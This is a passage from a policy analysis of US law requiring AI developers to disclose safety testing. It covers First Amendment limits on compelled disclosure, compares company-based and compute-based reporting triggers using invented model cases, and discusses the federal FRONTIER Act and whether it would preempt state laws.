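The climate ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, came nine days before that hearing and may be the best available guide to how courts would treat safety reports. It concerned two California laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change.

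A divided Ninth Circuit panel let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority comparing these figures to "product warnings in capital markets". The figures were factual and concerned the company itself, and no company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The judges also credited studies finding that mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

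The majority thought two other requirements were probably unconstitutional. One was to report emissions by suppliers, customers and other outsiders, using figures a company would have to collect from them or estimate. The other was all of SB 261. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports under SB 261 called for predictions about matters such as future legislation and lawsuits, and judgements about how climate change should affect a company's strategy. The majority saw these as subjective opinions on a politically contested subject, and applied strict scrutiny.

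The court also thought that California had less restrictive ways to reduce emissions, such as regulating them directly. This will seem odd to anyone who favours disclosure as the lighter form of regulation. By the same reasoning, a state might find it easier to require a safeguard against AI-assisted cyberattacks than to make a company publish its opinion of the risk.

### Four possible duties

No court seems to have ruled on a law that requires AI safety results, so applying these cases to one involves some guesswork.

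| Duty | Closest comparison | Exposure to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| State which tests the company ran | Facts about training data under AB 2013 | Lowest |
| Publish the scores | A company's own emissions figures | Low, unless the categories are contested |
| Explain why a model is not frontier | Emissions figures if the answer is a measurement, AB 587 if it is an opinion | Depends on the wording |
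| Give an opinion on catastrophic risk | Climate risk reports under SB 261 | Highest |

A requirement to list tests looks safest in court because the list only records what the company did. "We ran no biology tests" is an embarrassing statement, but it is a fact about a product on sale and doesn't commit the company to a view on whether the omission mattered. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are warier of disclosures that imply a product is harmful or undercut the company's own message. A company might use that argument against having to disclose that it ran no tests, but the argument would be stronger against a law that added a warning written by the state.

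A requirement to publish scores is slightly more open to legal challenge than a requirement to list tests, because someone has to decide what counts as a failure. If OpenAI publishes the share of answers that break its own policies, it is applying its own standard. A state that imposed a standard for a subject such as political persuasion would come closer to AB 587. But scores are more useful to customers than a list of tests, which should help a state show that its law advances a real interest. Companies would also find it hard to defend scores as trade secrets when a customer with access to the model can measure something similar.

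A requirement to explain why a model is not frontier could carry almost no legal risk or quite a lot, depending on what the company must explain. If "frontier" means more than 10²⁶ operations, the company can answer with a number. If the company must instead explain why it considers a model too weak to need a full evaluation, it has to give its reasons, which Smith treated differently from the policy itself. A legislature could avoid much of this problem by requiring the company to name the rule it applied and the measurement it relied on, much as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Luna's biology tests.

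An opinion on catastrophic risk is the most open to challenge of the four because it is a prediction, and people disagree about how likely a given model is to contribute to an attack that kills 50 people. This affects SB 53, which makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. California could reply that each company summarises an assessment made under its own framework, so the state is not telling it what to conclude. That reasonably distinguishes SB 53 from SB 261, but the state still defines the risk, and Smith gave little weight to the fact that AB 587 covered only existing policies.

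The ruling on outsiders' emissions also supports letting companies that fine-tune another developer's model report only what they know, because a law that made them report that developer's training or tests would resemble the rule on suppliers' emissions.

### Where lawyers disagree

Much of the ranking above depends on courts treating test results as commercial speech. Judge Mark Bennett, who dissented in part in the climate case, did not think emissions data became commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). He had also been on the panel that decided *X Corp.*, in which Smith warned against treating anything that might influence a customer as commercial, since a law could then make a platform reveal its managers' political affiliations. xAI can use that warning against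 Judge Bernal's reasoning, but it should apply less to safety scores than to emissions data, because the scores describe how the product itself behaves.

The law professor Eric Goldman read the Supreme Court differently. In *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), he thought it was increasingly signalling that all compelled corporate speech should count as commercial. The Knight First Amendment Institute supports California, even though it is a free-speech organisation. Its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues for giving governments substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products.

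Lawyers who agree that a disclosure is commercial disagree about whether *Zauderer* applies to any factual, uncontroversial disclosure or only to those that correct deception. Under the narrower reading, a state could still use *Zauderer* if it showed with evidence that companies were misleading customers by calling capable models "not frontier". In the climate case, California argued that it was preventing misleading speech, but the judges found too little evidence in the record to support the claim.

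No company seems to have brought a free-speech challenge to SB 53, and commentary on xAI's case mentions none against New York's RAISE Act. Transformer reports that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten both laws and the Illinois act. However, Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which could rule differently.

A court can also strike down one part of a law and keep the rest. In both *X Corp.* and the climate case, the Ninth Circuit sent the lawsuit back for a trial judge to decide whether the lawful provisions could stand alone. A legislature that wants companies to publish both scores and risk opinions would be wise to put the two requirements in separate clauses and state that each remains in force if a court strikes down the other.

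## Placing the duty on the company instead of the model

A law could avoid defining frontier models by requiring every company above a certain level of spending or revenue to report on its models, whatever it calls them. California, New York and Illinois partly take this approach. They place their heavier duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but even those companies must report only on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

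### The argument for regulating companies

In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published the fullest case for this approach, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). The paper proposes that rules for frontier AI should apply to any company that spends heavily on AI research and development. Its sample wording covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on this in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though the figure is only an illustration. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are building frontier systems.

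They argue that compute thresholds already miss capable small models. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics. The bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

Compute is also getting harder to count. If a training run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? If a large model helps invent a more efficient design, does a small model built to that design inherit the large model's status? Legislators could answer these questions, but each state might answer differently, and companies would have a reason to arrange their training around the answers.

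One argument for a compute threshold, made in *Regulating the AI Frontier* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is that it automatically exempts small developers, because the largest training runs cost so much. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that compute also gave regulators some warning, because scaling laws roughly predicted what a planned training run would produce. That warning is less useful when more of a model's improvement comes from reinforcement learning and from computation at the time of use.

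Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject dangerous capabilities as a trigger. Experts disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and the capabilities may appear partway through training. Worse, a company that takes on legal duties by discovering a dangerous capability has a reason not to look for one. This problem is serious if the company chooses its own tests, but less so if the law makes every developer run the same named test.

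Their best argument for including minor models is that models can be more dangerous together. Suppose a company's flagship is a skilled agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons, while a much weaker model from the same company has it. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but the pair could be. A hundred models that each took little computation to train may also do, in parallel, what one large model can. A report on the flagship alone would miss both dangers.

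Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. Regulators approve individual drugs because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. The GPT-4o update fits the comparison because OpenAI changed the behaviour of a product that people already relied on.

### What a company trigger would require for minor models

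A company trigger determines which companies have duties, but the legislature must still decide which of their products those duties cover. The trigger alone therefore does not require a report on a cheap model. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave this decision open and say that a wide range of requirements, light or strict, would fit their proposal. To cover GPT-4.1, a law would also have to require qualifying companies to report on every general-purpose model they release to the public.

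Anthropic's July 2025 proposal is more specific about the duties. A company above a revenue or spending cutoff would have to publish system cards and its safety framework, and certify that it was complying with the framework. The proposal's examples of possible cutoffs were annual revenue of about $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year.

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* makes no exception for cheaper models in its system card requirement. However, its scope clause covers companies developing frontier models, which it defines by a mixture of computation, cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, and Anthropic described the plan as applying only to "the largest AI systems and developers". A company that wanted to publish nothing about a cheap model could argue that the rules concerned only its largest systems. One sentence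 extending the system card requirement to every public release would rule out that argument.

### Four triggers and three hard cases

Invented cases show how the possible triggers differ. Plover is a cheap model from a rich company, trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and deliberately made weaker than the company's flagship. Tern comes from a small company, was trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and ranks fourth in the world at finding flaws in software.

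The third case is a spin-off. A developer that spends $1.3 billion a year on research moves the team that builds its cheap models into a new company, Dunlin, with $400 million of the budget. The parent now spends $900 million, so both companies fall below a $1 billion threshold. Dunlin's first model takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

The table is based on two assumptions: a company trigger covers every general-purpose model the company releases, and the combined trigger works as it does in California, where a company must publish a full report only if both the company and the model exceed their thresholds.

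| Trigger | Plover | Tern | Dunlin's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model took over 10²⁶ operations | No report | No report | No report |
| Model matches the leaders on a named dangerous ability | Probably no report | Report | Depends on its score |
| Company spends over $1 billion a year | Report | No report | Report only if the law adds the two companies together |
| Company size and model compute, both required | No report | No report | No report |

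A trigger that requires both company size and compute to meet a threshold covers the fewest models, because a model is exempt if either falls short. If meeting either threshold were enough, Plover would need a report, but Tern still would not. Of the four triggers, only capability covers Tern, and only company size is sure to cover Plover.

The spin-off is the easiest case to fix. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording refers to a single "individual or entity", although they accept elsewhere that a law may need to treat closely related companies as a group. California already counts affiliates' revenue. If a law also counted affiliates' spending, Dunlin and its parent would be back at $1.3 billion. The parent could escape by selling Dunlin outright, but it would have to give up control of the business just to avoid some reports.

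### Harmless products and capable newcomers

If the duty fell on the company, large companies would also have to report on the many models they release that worry nobody. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal avoids some of these reports by leaving out specialised systems, such as a program that only classifies images. Whether the remaining reports are too great a burden depends on their cost. At an assumed $200 an hour, the 960 hours estimated earlier for 16 short reports would cost $192,000, or about 0.02% of a $1 billion research budget. Even at 300 hours a report, the cost would be about 0.1% of that budget.

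It may also seem unfair that Plover needs a report when an identical model from a start-up does not. One justification is that large companies tend to have large audiences. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that an attack on a very widely used system could cause great harm even if the model itself had no catastrophic abilities. However, revenue or the number of users would be a better measure of audience size than research spending, since a company can spend billions before it has many customers.

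The more serious weakness is that this approach would miss a newcomer like Tern. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the line high enough to spare start-ups and let regulators concentrate on a few firms. They expect the companies at the frontier to change much more slowly than the models. That is plausible for overall ability, because frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but less convincing for a single skill such as hacking. Their own argument against compute also weakens their case here, because if better methods let developers reach dangerous abilities with less computation, some will also reach them with less money.

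A capability test for smaller companies, like the one California could add to its compute threshold, would cover part of this gap. Tern's developer would have to pay for the test, and the list of tests would need regular revision.

### Washington and the states

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and much of the federal effort had gone into overriding state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president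 nor an agency can cancel state laws this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The White House has opposed even narrow state bills. Utah's HB 286 used the 10²⁶ threshold and put its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year, so it would not have covered Plover or Tern. The administration told a Utah Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

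In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft in the House. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's rules for frontier models and its three-year restriction on state laws. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the restriction.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which bases its requirements on both compute and company size. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report on it. Large developers must also have a safety framework and a yearly audit. A developer counts as large if, together with its affiliates, it had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. Developers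 in a third tier, above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

These thresholds would cover some well-funded laboratories that California's $500 million revenue threshold excludes, because $1 billion over three years is about $333 million a year. But a laboratory with almost no revenue would still avoid the heavier duties, however much it spent. The bill's definition of an affiliate also mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this might exclude a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. That is presumably a drafting error, but it matters for a spin-off like Dunlin.

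None of the tiers would require a report on Plover or Tern, because a company's size would increase its duties but not the number of models they cover. The new Commerce Department official who would run the system could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the requirements to smaller models if they became more dangerous.

The bill could also stop states from filling the gap. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, outside audits or incident reporting. A state that wanted Plover's hacking scores could argue that the ban does not apply because Plover is not frontier. A company could answer that Congress meant to reserve rules about hacking risk for the federal government. If the company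 won, no American government could require the scores without a new Act of Congress. A state law on chatbots that encourage delusions would have a better chance, because it concerns a different harm and the bill expressly preserves laws protecting minors.

In November Trahan released a revised summary of her bill, which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. California could then extend SB 53 to cheaper models, though courts might have to decide what "more protective" means. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats won both chambers in November, but if the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and Trahan would have to reintroduce it. None of the changes listed in the roundup would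 require reports on models below the threshold.

At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that differing state definitions of AI products create uncertainty and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. Alan Butler, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Basing the duty on company size would meet part of Schruers's concern, since most small businesses would be exempt in every state.

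### Is SB 53 enough for the whole country?

Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that federal law should require practices like those in SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, thinks such laws require too little. It argued in 2026 that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, and that each of the three leading developers had weakened or circumvented its own commitments in the past two years. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act partly addresses that complaint. As a national standard, SB 53 would be even weaker for the models it doesn't cover.

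By June 2026 Anthropic was calling for mandatory independent testing and a government power to block dangerous deployments, in addition to disclosure, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic (2026) set the compute threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and limited the rules to developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. That compute threshold would cover Plover but not Tern or Siskin, the $8 million model distilled from a flagship. Anthropic accepted that a capability threshold might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

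When OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, it already favoured capability as the trigger. Such a rule could cover GPT-6.1 Terra and Tern, but probably not a change like the GPT-4o update.

The White House Accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed on 29 September, applies its commitments to companies and provides for internal controls and outside auditors. But it is not legally binding, and an audit of a company's controls does not give the public the test results for a cheap model.
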